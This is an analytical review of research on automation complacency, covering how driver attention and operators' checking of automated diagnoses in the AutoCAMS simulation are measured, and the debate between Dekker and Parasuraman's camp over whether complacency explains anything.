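In 2017, Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström proposed minimum required attention, a standard that takes the situation into account. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, explain how to apply it. The analyst first uses the traffic rules, the road layout and the driver's intended route to identify the target areas that the driver must check. Each target area has a zone on the driver's path, and the driver must get information from the area while inside that zone.

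In their example, a driver who intends to go straight across a main road must first check for traffic from the right and from the left. The driver glances right and happens to look at a cyclist riding away from the junction. An eye tracker that records only the target would count this as a look at a cyclist, who is irrelevant to the driver's route. Under minimum required attention, it counts as a check for traffic from the right. The driver must still check the left, even if no car is coming, because the driver needs to know that the road is empty. Whatever happens during the crossing, the driver is attentive after making both checks properly and inattentive after skipping the one to the left. Once the required checks are complete, the driver may look at something unrelated to driving.

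A large gap in the standard is that there is no straightforward way to determine how much looking is enough. A quick glance may be enough to see that a road is empty, but judging the speed of an approaching car may take longer. Drivers also notice things in their peripheral vision that an eye tracker cannot record. An analyst has to infer the purpose of each glance by hand, and Ahlström and colleagues recommend checking whether different analysts agree. The method is therefore better at showing that a driver never checked an area than that the driver checked it too seldom. The standard also does not obviously require less attention when the car is steering itself, since the traffic rules and the route stay the same.

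### The best glance for a driver who trusts the car

A modeller can calculate an optimum for drivers if they specify what the driver wants. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, simulated drivers who search for something on a screen in the car. Their model has one controller for driving, one for the search and a supervisor that decides where to look. Each learns by trial and error to maximise expected reward over time. While the simulated driver looks at the screen, uncertainty about the road grows. Once the expected benefit of continuing the search no longer justifies the risk to the driving, the supervisor moves the driver's gaze back to the road.

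The model predicts longer glances at the screen on straight roads than in curves, and longer glances when a lane-centring system helps to steer. Jokinen and colleagues tested its predictions against a laboratory dataset and recordings of people driving on real roads, and report that it captured how glances changed with speed and lane assistance. This suggests that drivers who look away from the road for longer when the car helps to steer are responding sensibly, at least given their goals, and that longer glances are not in themselves a sign of complacency.

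The simulated driver looks away for longer with lane centring because it has learned to tolerate more uncertainty about the road, which is how the model represents trust in the automation. The calculation does not show that these glances are safe, and the researchers say that multitasking at the wheel need not be rational or best. As with Carbonell's model, a close fit to a driver who trusted the system too much would not justify the long glances. To use the model as a standard for supervision, someone would have to base the tolerance for uncertainty on how often the lane-centring system fails and how harmful those failures are.

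## Checking an automated diagnosis: experiments with full verification as the standard

How often someone should look at a gauge or a road depends on costs and failure rates that are hard to establish. Checking one piece of advice from an automated aid looks simpler. If the aid reports a blocked valve, a few readings will confirm or refute the diagnosis, and a researcher can list them in advance and record which ones the operator looks at. Researchers call this kind of checking verification. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology based a series of experiments on such lists, which they treated as a normative model of the kind Moray and Inagaki had called for.

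### A simulated life-support system

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of control-room work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe it in detail in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The participant supervises a space capsule's life support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks, sticks open or becomes blocked, or a sensor fails. A red alarm then comes on, and a clock shows how long the fault has lasted. The participant has to identify the cause, order the right repair from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. After a wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues until the right one is complete.

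An aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. Some versions also list the actions to take, and the most automated version carries them out once the participant agrees. Meanwhile, the participant has two smaller jobs: recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking an icon that appears about twice a minute.

AutoCAMS hides the readings that would confirm or refute a diagnosis. Participants have to click on a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of recent values to see it, and it stays visible for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each participant opened between the alarm and the repair order. Verifying a simple fault takes two readings, and a moderately complex one takes three or four. The most complex faults require two readings and two interventions in the system to distinguish between two possible causes.

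The verification score is the share of the listed items that the participant checked, from 0 for none to 1 for full verification. One advantage over eye tracking is that participants can't read a hidden value in their peripheral vision. The score ignores anything they looked at before the alarm, even a few seconds before, but a reading taken before a fault may not show its symptoms anyway.

### What people learned from the aid's failures

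Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced this way of measuring complacency in an experiment published in 2008. They trained 24 people in two groups. Both groups heard that the aid might fail, but only one saw it give false diagnoses during training. In the test, the group that had seen false diagnoses checked the aid more thoroughly, though both groups fell short of full verification. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, which is known as a commission error.

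In a second experiment that year, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey changed the kind of failure that people saw in training. The aid raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults in one group and worked perfectly in the other. The researchers told everyone that it might fail and warned them to cross-check. The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

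On average, participants opened 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 participants (74%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The missed alarms in training had no detectable effect on either result. The researchers had excluded a 24th participant for not following the set procedure for detecting faults, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the number who followed the wrong diagnosis as 18 of 24.

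Missed alarms in training did affect how people watched the system between alarms. The group that had experienced them opened about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with 14 in the second group. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm in the test, 18% of the first group and 80% of the second made an omission error, overlooking the fault because the automation gave no alert. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the second group had apparently learned from one failure what the first had learned in training.

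An earlier conference paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the opposite pattern. False diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely between alarms. In both cases, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail. A general feeling of self-satisfaction would be an odd explanation for this, since it should affect how people treat both functions. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to distinguish between the two functions, and recommend that training include failures of each.

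The researchers treated fewer clicks between alarms as a sign of more complacency, but did not calculate how many clicks the situation warranted. People who caught the first fault that triggered no alarm had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than people who missed it. The comparison had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference, but it does not support inferring poor monitoring from the omission errors.

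Verification was a better predictor of who would spot the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, people who later spotted the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. The verification score can therefore identify people at risk of following a wrong diagnosis before the aid makes one, which a count of missed failures cannot do.

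In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how good and bad experiences with the aid combine. They tested 88 engineering students in four groups. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session, and for half the students it also gave a wrong one at the start. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44.

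In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking at a high rate even after it recovered. Longer runs of correct diagnoses did not significantly change the number of errors. Among students who had not seen an early failure, six of 22 erred after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. If reliable automation gradually makes people careless, one would expect more students to err after the longer run.

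### Whether skipping a check is irrational

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that the incomplete checking in these experiments could not be a rational strategy. Their argument has some force, because the researchers set the standard in advance and could apply it whether or not the aid was wrong. But the standard specifies what someone needs to open to be certain of a diagnosis, not whether certainty is worth the effort. It ignores the effort each check takes, and it requires the same checks whether the aid is wrong once in ten diagnoses or once in ten thousand.

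As with a look in Sheridan's model, a full check is worthwhile only if it saves more on average than it costs.

In the 2012 paper, people with an aid took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to order the correct repair, so 15 seconds is a reasonable guess for a full check. A wrong repair wastes a minute, and diagnosing the fault again might take another minute. Judged by time alone, checking is worthwhile only if the aid is wrong in more than one in eight diagnoses.

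| Cost of following a wrong diagnosis | A 15-second check is worthwhile if the aid is wrong more than |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | once in 8 diagnoses |
| 10 minutes | once in 40 |
| 1 hour | once in 240 |

The aid in Bahner and colleagues' test was wrong in one of its 12 diagnoses. Accepting all of them unchecked would have lost an average of ten seconds per diagnosis, less than the 15 seconds a check took. With a real crew in the capsule, a wrong repair could be far worse than an hour's delay, and checking every diagnosis would be worthwhile even with a very reliable aid. But there was no crew, and the students received a fixed fee for completing the study, so like the participants in the 1990s they had to guess how much an error mattered.

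Checking only some of the readings can also be sensible. Suppose a diagnosis has four relevant readings, each taking four seconds to open and read. The first would expose 80% of wrong diagnoses, and the other three would expose the rest. If the aid is wrong one time in 20 and following a wrong diagnosis wastes two minutes, opening the first reading saves 4.8 seconds on average, slightly more than the four seconds it takes. Opening the other three would take 12 seconds and save 1.2. The best strategy is therefore to open only the first reading, which gives a verification score of 0.25.

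There is some evidence that people were economising in this way. In the first experiment of their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues distinguished the readings necessary to verify a diagnosis from a longer list of merely relevant ones. Over three 40-minute blocks, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers suggested that this might be an optimisation. If the 60% in the 2008 experiment refers to a similarly long list, part of that shortfall may have been harmless.

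Participants also checked less when checking was harder. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the most complex. People with the most automated aid mainly skipped the interventions, which took the most time. Either a lazy person or one who weighed the time and effort each step took would do something similar.

Other results fit a rational strategy less well. People who judged the aid's reliability from experience should have checked less as correct diagnoses accumulated, but participants' checking of the necessary readings remained steady. They may have settled into a routine. A routine can come close to the best strategy without anyone having worked it out, and it can also persist after circumstances have changed.

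The scoring makes some shortfall almost inevitable. Nobody can score above 1, so extra checks on one fault cannot make up for a slip on another. A few ordinary slips by people who were trying to check everything may explain a group average of 93.5%, but an average of 60% is much harder to explain that way.

### A rule as the standard

The best defence of full verification as the standard is that Reichenbach and colleagues warned their students always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. Most checks took only a few clicks, and the students had been trained to interpret the readings. They also had good reason to be cautious, because they knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

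On this view, the experimenters had already decided that checking was worth the time, and it was not up to the participants to reconsider. The instruction sets a clear standard, as a checklist does for pilots, and participants' own estimates of the odds do not excuse ignoring it.

But the score then measures whether participants followed an instruction, not how well they judged which readings were worth checking. Compliance is a legitimate thing to measure, but skipping a reading does not rule out a rational strategy, because people can have good reasons for departing from a procedure, especially under time pressure and with two other tasks to do.

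Manzey and colleagues' comparison with unaided participants is firmer evidence that the aid harmed performance on the fault it misdiagnosed. Thirteen of the 14 people working without an aid identified that fault correctly, so the readings were evidently clear enough for trained people to interpret. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis.

Over the whole test, though, the aid prevented more errors than it caused. On the 18 earlier faults each person handled in the same three blocks, the aided groups ordered the right repair first nearly every time, while the unaided group did so about 91% of the time. Including the final fault, aided participants averaged about 0.4 wrong first repairs and unaided participants about 1.7. Using the aid was clearly a good decision. Fully checking its diagnoses as well would have been better still if full checks had caught the last error,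 but they often missed it.

Researchers could test whether participants open readings because they judge it worthwhile or only because they were told to. They could charge participants for each reading, pay them for correct diagnoses and tell them how often the aid is wrong, then calculate the best number of readings for each condition. Participants who were weighing the costs would open fewer readings when the price rose or the aid improved, while those only following the instruction would open the same number throughout.

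### Complete checks that missed the error

Of the 18 people in Manzey and colleagues' experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and seven had not. This means at most 35 of the 42 aided participants checked fully, so at least 31% of those who met the standard of full verification still made the error it was supposed to prevent. A 2008 conference paper by the same three researchers seems to describe the same experiment, so it probably does not count as separate evidence.

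People who recognised the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while people who followed the wrong diagnosis spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They thought it unlikely that the participants had misunderstood the readings, because the participants were well trained and the readings unambiguously contradicted the diagnosis. The unaided group's success supports this view.

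The timing is weaker evidence of inattention. A person who notices a contradiction will stop to examine it, so the longer looks may result from noticing rather than cause it. Two people could open the same reading with equal care, and only the one who realised that it did not fit would look longer. Equal times on the other faults also do not show equal attention.

Reichenbach and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was actually much lower. The fourth could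 not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth remembered all the contradictory information but could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

If the diagnosis had been right, the students would have seen a standard nitrogen flow. They may have glanced at the reading and seen what they expected, or they may have taken in nothing and inferred the reading from the diagnosis when the researchers asked. The researchers could not tell which had happened by asking after the decision. Only four of the 77 students who had caught the error failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, so poor memory alone is an unlikely explanation, though someone who has just discovered a contradiction has a particular reason to remember it.

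Researchers had seen something similar in monitoring tasks. In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman superimposed the display for an automated task on the display for a manual one, so that people doing the manual task had both in view. They still monitored the automation poorly, so the distance between displays could not have been the whole problem. Manzey and colleagues also cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the indicator showing what the flight management system was doing but still made errors about its mode.

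These cases are a problem for the idea that complacency consists only of moving attention, and the eyes with it, to other tasks. They fit a broader version, in which attention can leave a display while the eyes stay on it. But that version is harder to test, because an observer cannot see attention move.

### What a record of looks leaves out

A sampling rate measures how often an operator looks, but predicting how many failures the operator will catch also requires knowing how often a look registers a failure that is present. The earlier estimate, that an operator who looks at random seven times an hour misses half of all six-minute failures, holds only if every look registers. If only 60% do, the operator misses about 66%, the same as someone who looks 4.2 times an hour with full attention. An eye tracker would record seven looks an hour whether all of them registered or only 60% did.

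Looking more often can make up for inattentive looks if each look has a separate chance of registering. In this example, with a 60% chance per look, about 12 looks an hour would be enough. But an operator who is convinced that the nitrogen flow is normal could misread it on every look for the same reason, and then extra looks would help very little. The students who had opened all the right readings needed a reason to doubt the diagnosis, not more data. An early failure of the aid seems to have given others such a reason.

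The length of each look can help show whether someone took in a reading, since nobody can register a number in a glance too short to read it. But a long look does not prove attention. In AutoCAMS, a reading stays open for ten seconds whether or not anyone is thinking about it, and a click does not prove that the person looked at it.

Moray's definition is hard to apply here. If every look counts as a sample, the 11 people who opened everything but still followed the wrong diagnosis did not undersample by the standard of full verification, so they were not complacent. Reichenbach and colleagues made a similar distinction when they described only six of their 11 as complacent in the "classical" sense. If a look counts only when the operator takes in the information, the inattentive people did undersample, but clicks and eye movements alone cannot measure the sampling rate.

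The first option keeps the measurement simple but gives odd results. Under it, a person counts as complacent for skipping the least informative of four readings after considering the odds, but not for opening all four out of habit and taking in none of them, which is closer to what most people mean by complacency.

The second option requires a test of what people noticed. Thackray and Touchstone used a simple one when they replaced aircraft altitudes with Xs, because participants had to respond to something they could only know by looking. In AutoCAMS, a researcher could occasionally display a plainly impossible reading and see whether the participant reported it. Asking questions after every diagnosis would give more detail, but people who expect questions will probably read more carefully, so the researchers would be measuring attention that their own questions had produced.

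## Whether complacency is an explanation or only a label

Even a perfect record of what an operator looked at and noticed would not show why the operator checked so little. Dekker, Hollnagel and Woods reject "complacency" as an explanation because they think the word only renames the behaviour while letting people feel they have explained it.

Their objection grew out of an argument about how to design automation. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, criticised dividing work between people and machines by listing what each does better. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", and the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed the first such list in 1951.) People who divide work this way assume that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argued that automation changes the rest of the job too. If pilots with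 an autopilot look at the altimeter less than before, looking less may be part of the new job rather than a lapse in the old one.

The "abracadabra" was a jibe at Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens's 2000 framework for designing automated systems. The framework listed complacency among the effects on people that designers should consider.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, then made complacency their guiding example of a folk model, an everyday label that people use as if it were a scientific explanation. They made three charges against folk models:

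1. They substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large concept into parts that someone can measure.
2. Nobody can falsify them, which means that no observation would show them to be wrong.
3. People easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to states of mind, which they can only infer, and more to characteristics of performance. In a field guide for accident investigators, Dekker describes a similar choice between treating human error, "under whatever label", as the cause of a mishap and treating it as a symptom of trouble deeper inside the system.

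In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied by defending the concepts of mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's current understanding of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, with help from computer models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be falsified. Their abstract does not mention complacency, although it was the 2004 paper's main example and Parasuraman had co-written the best-known experiment on it.

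A defence of trust as a concept does not automatically apply to complacency. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system before anything goes wrong, without deciding how much trust would be right. Complacency means too little monitoring, so measuring it also requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Some definitions of complacency also fail the test that Parasuraman and colleagues set for their own three concepts. If complacency simply means missing a malfunction, as it does for Singh and colleagues, it is not distinct from performance and cannot explain it.

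### One big word for another

SKYbrary notes that people sometimes dispute the term "complacency" and defines it as self-satisfaction with one's own performance coupled with unawareness of danger. To apply this definition, an investigator has to establish both, and neither is easier to observe than complacency itself.

One could say that an imaginary pilot was overconfident in the autopilot. One could also say that the pilot looked at the altimeter twice in ten minutes, answered six radio calls in the same time, and had flown 300 flights on which the autopilot held its altitude perfectly. Anyone with the records can check each part of the second statement. Researchers can also use it to design experiments, such as halving the radio calls to see whether pilots look at the altimeter more.

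Every definition replaces a word with other words, which is a fault only when the new words are as hard to check as the old one. Moray defines complacency as sampling below the optimal rate, which replaces the word with two quantities. The optimal rate may be hard to calculate, but people who disagree about it can at least point to the figure in dispute.

The model in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review tries to break complacency into parts. It also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both to an interaction between characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation. The personal factors are attitudes to technology and a lasting tendency towards complacency, which the model calls complacency potential. The other factors are workload, competing tasks, and how reliable the automation is and whether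 that reliability varies. Together these can draw attention away from the information needed to check the automation, so that the person loses awareness of the situation and may make an error. Going a long time without noticing a failure then encourages further neglect, and noticing one discourages it.

This largely answers the charge of substitution, because experimenters can set the reliability and the number of tasks and count the failures that people notice. The middle of the model is more open to the charge, because "complacency potential", "attentional bias" and "loss of situation awareness" are themselves large concepts, and linking them does not break any of them down.

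One way to test whether complacency explains anything in such a model is to compare the model's predictions with and without it. Suppose researchers can predict how often people will look at a gauge from the reliability of the automation, the number of other tasks and the time since the person last noticed a failure. They then add each person's score on a complacency questionnaire. If the score improves predictions for people the researchers have not tested before, a lasting disposition probably contributes to the behaviour. If it does not, they can leave the disposition out without making the predictions worse.

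Existing evidence does not settle which is true. The high scorers who monitored badly in Prinzel and colleagues' experiment may have been inattentive in general, so a fair test would also have to measure general inattentiveness.

"Complacency" could be a useful name for below-standard monitoring without explaining it, just as "recession" is a useful name for a sustained fall in output without explaining the fall. Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition uses the word roughly like this. But their model also includes complacency potential among the causes, and a reader who uses "complacency" for both will conclude that poor monitoring causes itself.

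### What would show a claim of complacency to be wrong

Dekker and Hollnagel cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Complacency can easily fail this test. An investigator can blame complacency when a pilot misses a failure, and say the pilot was complacent but lucky when the pilot catches it. Neither outcome would then count as evidence that the pilot was not complacent.

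Researchers have nevertheless made testable predictions about complacency, and some of these predictions failed. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students with the aid did not fall further behind those without it. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students did not follow a wrong diagnosis more often after a longer run of correct ones.

The researchers dropped or qualified the predictions that failed but kept the concept, which is reasonable. Experiments can falsify particular claims about temperature, such as that a certain metal melts at 600 degrees, but not the concept of temperature itself. So the charge that complacency cannot be falsified is too broad. It applies to a claim that someone was complacent if the accident is the only evidence, but not to a prediction about how a group will behave under stated conditions.

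The 2010 model is harder to judge because it gives the direction of each influence but not its size. Its feedback loop implies that people will check less after a long run without noticed failures. Reichenbach and colleagues' result counts against this, as does Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that people with highly reliable automation eventually checked more often. Both experiments had few people in each group. A supporter of the model could also say that practice had made the other tasks easier and freed attention for monitoring. That may be true, but if supporters can always add such a factor afterwards, no single result can refute the model. Parasuraman and Manzey describe it as a heuristic framework for further research. To test the feedback loop, researchers would have to hold the tasks and instructions constant, allow for practice, and state beforehand how large a decline in checking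 they expect.

The claim that attention causes the misses can become impossible to refute in a similar way. In the earlier example, an operator who looks at random seven times an hour misses half of all six-minute failures. If the operator misses more than half, a supporter of the claim can say that some looks did not register, and can always find a share of unregistered looks that fits the result.

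| Failures missed | Share of looks that must have registered |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 15% |

If researchers calculate the right-hand column from the left-hand one, no miss rate of 50% or more can contradict the account. They need a separate measure of attention, such as whether the operator reports occasional impossible readings. If the operator reports nine out of ten of those that appear during a look, about 90% of looks are registering, and the operator should miss about 53% of failures. A miss rate of 90% would then be strong evidence against the attention account, provided the impossible readings are about as easy to notice as real failures. The operator might instead have seen the readings that indicated a failure without understanding what they meant.

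### Flach's circle

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned researchers against treating situation awareness as a cause. He argued that if they think of it as an object inside a person's head, they risk circular reasoning, in which awareness becomes "the cause of itself". He had no objection to the term as a description of a phenomenon, because a description invites research into how a system's design affects its users' performance.

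Dekker later applied the warning to complacency in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). In the circular argument he describes, someone lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost situation awareness. Dekker directs this criticism at the 2010 model and credits the exchange to Flach, although Flach's abstract discusses only situation awareness.

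One can infer a cause from its effect without circularity. A doctor may infer an infection from a patient's fever, and then explain the fever by the infection. This is sound as long as the doctor can check for the infection another way, such as with a blood test, and would give up the explanation if the test came back negative. The reasoning becomes circular only if the fever is the sole evidence of infection and the doctor will accept no other.

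For complacency, the equivalent of the blood test is evidence from before the failure. In Bahner and colleagues' second experiment, people who later followed a wrong diagnosis had already skipped many of the relevant readings on earlier faults. A researcher could use these records to explain the errors without circular reasoning, because the records predate the aid's wrong diagnosis.

But the explanation in that case is that people had opened about half the readings. Calling them complacent adds nothing unless it means something more, such as an attitude that made them open so few. The researcher would then need separate evidence of that attitude. Otherwise the explanation is circular again, because the only evidence of complacency is the small number of readings opened, which complacency was supposed to explain.

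The 2010 model is not circular in the laboratory, where experimenters set the reliability and workload and can record how often people check. Dekker's criticism is much stronger when someone uses the model to explain an accident. Often nobody has recorded how frequently the crew checked anything, so the investigator can infer complacency, inattention and lost awareness only from the outcome.

Dekker has also recalled that Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, told an early conference on situation awareness that constructs cannot cause anything. A construct is a concept that researchers define to study something they cannot observe directly. Billings was literally right about the concept itself, but the state it refers to might be a cause. If pilots who report high trust before a flight then check less, and raising or lowering their trust changes how much they check, trust is affecting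 their behaviour even though "trust" is a construct. Researchers could show the same for a complacent attitude if they could measure it separately from the checking it is supposed to affect.

### Unlike cases under one name

Later writers quote a passage from Wiener's 1981 paper that says experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency. According to the passage, complacency leads to skipped checklists, poorly monitored instruments, neglected navigational aids, shortcuts and poor judgment. A cause that comes with experience and leads to almost any kind of lapse will fit almost any accident involving an experienced crew.

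Dekker and Hollnagel also cite the investigation of a Delta Air Lines crash at Boston in 1973, in which a DC-9 struck a sea wall short of the runway in fog. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had failed to monitor their altitude and were preoccupied with questionable information from the flight director, an instrument that shows pilots how to steer. If so, they were paying too much attention to one instrument, which is hard to describe as self-satisfaction.

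Gawron cites a writer who blamed over-reliance on automation for the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. In that account, the aircraft was low, slow and short of power as it approached rising ground, and its automation prevented the pilot from raising the nose because that would have caused a stall. The account does not mention how often the pilot checked anything. A more common explanation is that the crew set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter an angle of 3.3 degrees.

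The differences matter because each case calls for a different remedy.

| Case | What the crew apparently did | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, 1972 | Worked on a landing-gear light while nobody watched the altitude | Assigning one pilot to do nothing but fly |
| Boston, 1973 | Concentrated on a misleading instrument | Making the instrument's setting clearer, or abandoning the approach |
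| Strasbourg, 1992 | Probably entered a rate of descent instead of an angle | Displaying the two settings so that nobody could confuse them |
| L-1011 first officers | Became passive after months with highly automated equipment | More practice in flying by hand |

An investigator who wrote "complacency" for all four would probably recommend that crews be more vigilant. More vigilance would do little to help a crew that had misunderstood a setting, because people who think they have set an angle of 3.3 degrees may look at the display and see what they expect.

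A broad concept is justified when the unlike cases it covers share a mechanism. Gravity, for example, explains both falling apples and the orbits of planets. Parasuraman and Manzey claim to have found such a mechanism for complacency and automation bias, which they regard as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention playing a central role in both.

The experiments only partly support a shared mechanism. In monitoring tasks and in diagnosis, some people looked at the right information but did not take it in, which suggests that attention matters in both. But people who saw the aid fail in training became more careful only about the function they had seen fail, which does not fit a single state of complacency. Attention could still be involved in both kinds of task if people learn separately how much each function needs watching. In that case, an operator's carelessness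 about one function would be a poor guide to how carefully they monitor the others.

Under Moray's definition, the Boston crew were complacent only if they looked at the altimeter less often than they should have, given everything else they had to do. If the Strasbourg crew looked at the autopilot display often enough but misread it, they were not complacent.

### Whether Moray and Inagaki showed that complacency is nonsense

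Dekker's 2015 article responded to Joost de Winter, an engineer who had suggested a way to end the dispute the year before. De Winter proposed that researchers treat concepts such as situation awareness as operational, meaning that they stand for the result of a particular measurement and not for something in the mind. Researchers could then use a complacency score for prediction without having to decide whether complacency is real.

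Dekker called this a cop-out. He argued that researchers do not keep to it, because they go on to count losses of awareness and treat them as causes. He said investigators and courts do not keep to it either, because they take such terms to name a real failing in a person. He thinks the people who introduced the terms share responsibility for that. The way others use a term is a good reason to choose terms carefully, though it is not evidence about whether the term refers to anything. A researcher who means only that someone sampled too seldom could say "undersampled", which would be just as useful for prediction and harder to mistake for a judgment of character.

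In the same article, Dekker wrote that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be "in a word, nonsense". This is wrong, because their requirement for proof of undersampling sets a condition for using the word correctly, and a word with such a condition has a meaning. Anaemia is likewise a meaningful diagnosis, even though doctors need a blood test to establish it and cannot rely on a pale face.

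In 2003 Moray classified operators as complacent, eutactic or sceptical, so he probably did not think he had proved the term "complacent" empty. Bagheri and Jamieson also treated the 2000 argument as a usable test, and they calculated an optimum in order to apply it.

Dekker may have meant only that it is nonsense to infer complacency from a missed failure, as people usually do. If so, he is right. He could add that hardly anyone outside a laboratory has calculated an optimal rate, so nearly every accusation of complacency lacks support. But an unsupported accusation may still be true, and better evidence could support it. If a flight recorder captured the crew's eye movements and a sound model showed that they looked at the altimeter a tenth as often as they should have, the charge would meet Moray and Inagaki's condition, which would be impossible if "complacency" had no meaning.

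Dekker's other work makes it harder for him to rely on their argument. Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith (2010) wrote in *Situation awareness* that theories of awareness have to deal with questions raised by objectivism, normativism and elementarism. Roughly, objectivism assumes one true situation to compare a person's understanding with, normativism assumes a standard for what the person ought to have known, and elementarism treats understanding as a collection of separate pieces.

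Moray and Inagaki's test makes the first two assumptions. It compares an operator with an optimum someone else has calculated, often from a failure rate the operator did not know. Someone who rejects such standards can still use Moray and Inagaki's argument against people who accept them, since a missed failure proves nothing even by those standards, but the argument then shows only that those people have reasoned badly.

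The 2004 paper faulted folk models for not breaking large concepts into measurable parts. Despite an apparent conflict, the questions about elementarism are compatible with that criticism if the two concern different things. For example, a researcher can divide a pilot's behaviour into looks, button presses and radio calls while doubting that the pilot's understanding of a situation can be divided in the same way.

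Moray's version of complacency does well by the standards of Dekker and Hollnagel's 2004 paper. It consists of measurable parts, an eye-tracking record could show it to be false, and it applies only where someone can estimate an optimum. It also describes performance instead of a state of mind, as the paper recommended. But it cannot explain why an operator undersampled.

### Awareness as a property of the system

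Paul Salmon and his colleagues answered Dekker in the same journal issue with *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015). They agreed with most of his criticism but wanted to keep the concept of situation awareness. They proposed treating awareness as belonging to a whole system of people and equipment, so that any loss of awareness is the system's rather than an individual's.

Their main example is a crash near Kerang in Australia, where a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing and 11 passengers died. The driver had used the crossing about once a week for seven years without ever meeting a train. According to Salmon and colleagues, he checked the warning lights but did not perceive that they were flashing. They found that nobody had passed on reports of earlier near misses across the system, that a risk assessment had understated the danger of the crossing, and that features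 of the site hid the approaching train.

Seven years of weekly trips is about 360 crossings. From that experience alone, the driver could be 95% confident only that the chance of meeting a train on any one trip was below about 0.8%. Even a much smaller chance would justify checking the lights, because a collision would be so serious. The driver apparently did check them, so a count of his looks might find no undersampling. His experience may explain why he saw what he expected, and the lack of near-miss reports may explain why nobody had improved the crossing.

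Salmon and colleagues also restated the circular argument. They proposed that the system loses awareness because awareness is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from interactions between the parts of a system. In this version, we know that awareness is emergent because it cannot be reduced to what any individual is thinking. This no longer accuses the individual, but it would apply equally to every accident, so it explains no particular one. The things that went wrong at Kerang explain the collision there, and an investigator could list them without mentioning awareness.

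Their approach is useful in suggesting that monitoring may be better assessed for a whole crew than for one person. In the earlier example where the best rate is 7 looks an hour, suppose that two pilots each look 3.5 times an hour, at random and independently. Each looks half as often as a lone operator should, but together they look at the best rate, provided that whichever pilot notices a failure tells the other. If both pilots instead stop looking because each believes the other is watching, the crew undersamples badly. The cause would then be a misunderstanding about who was responsible, which a study of either pilot's attitude to automation would probably miss.

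### Operators as their designers imagine them

Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, described a similar split in research on automation surprises, in which automation does something its operators did not expect. Some researchers compare an individual's thinking with a norm, while others study how people and equipment make sense of a situation together.

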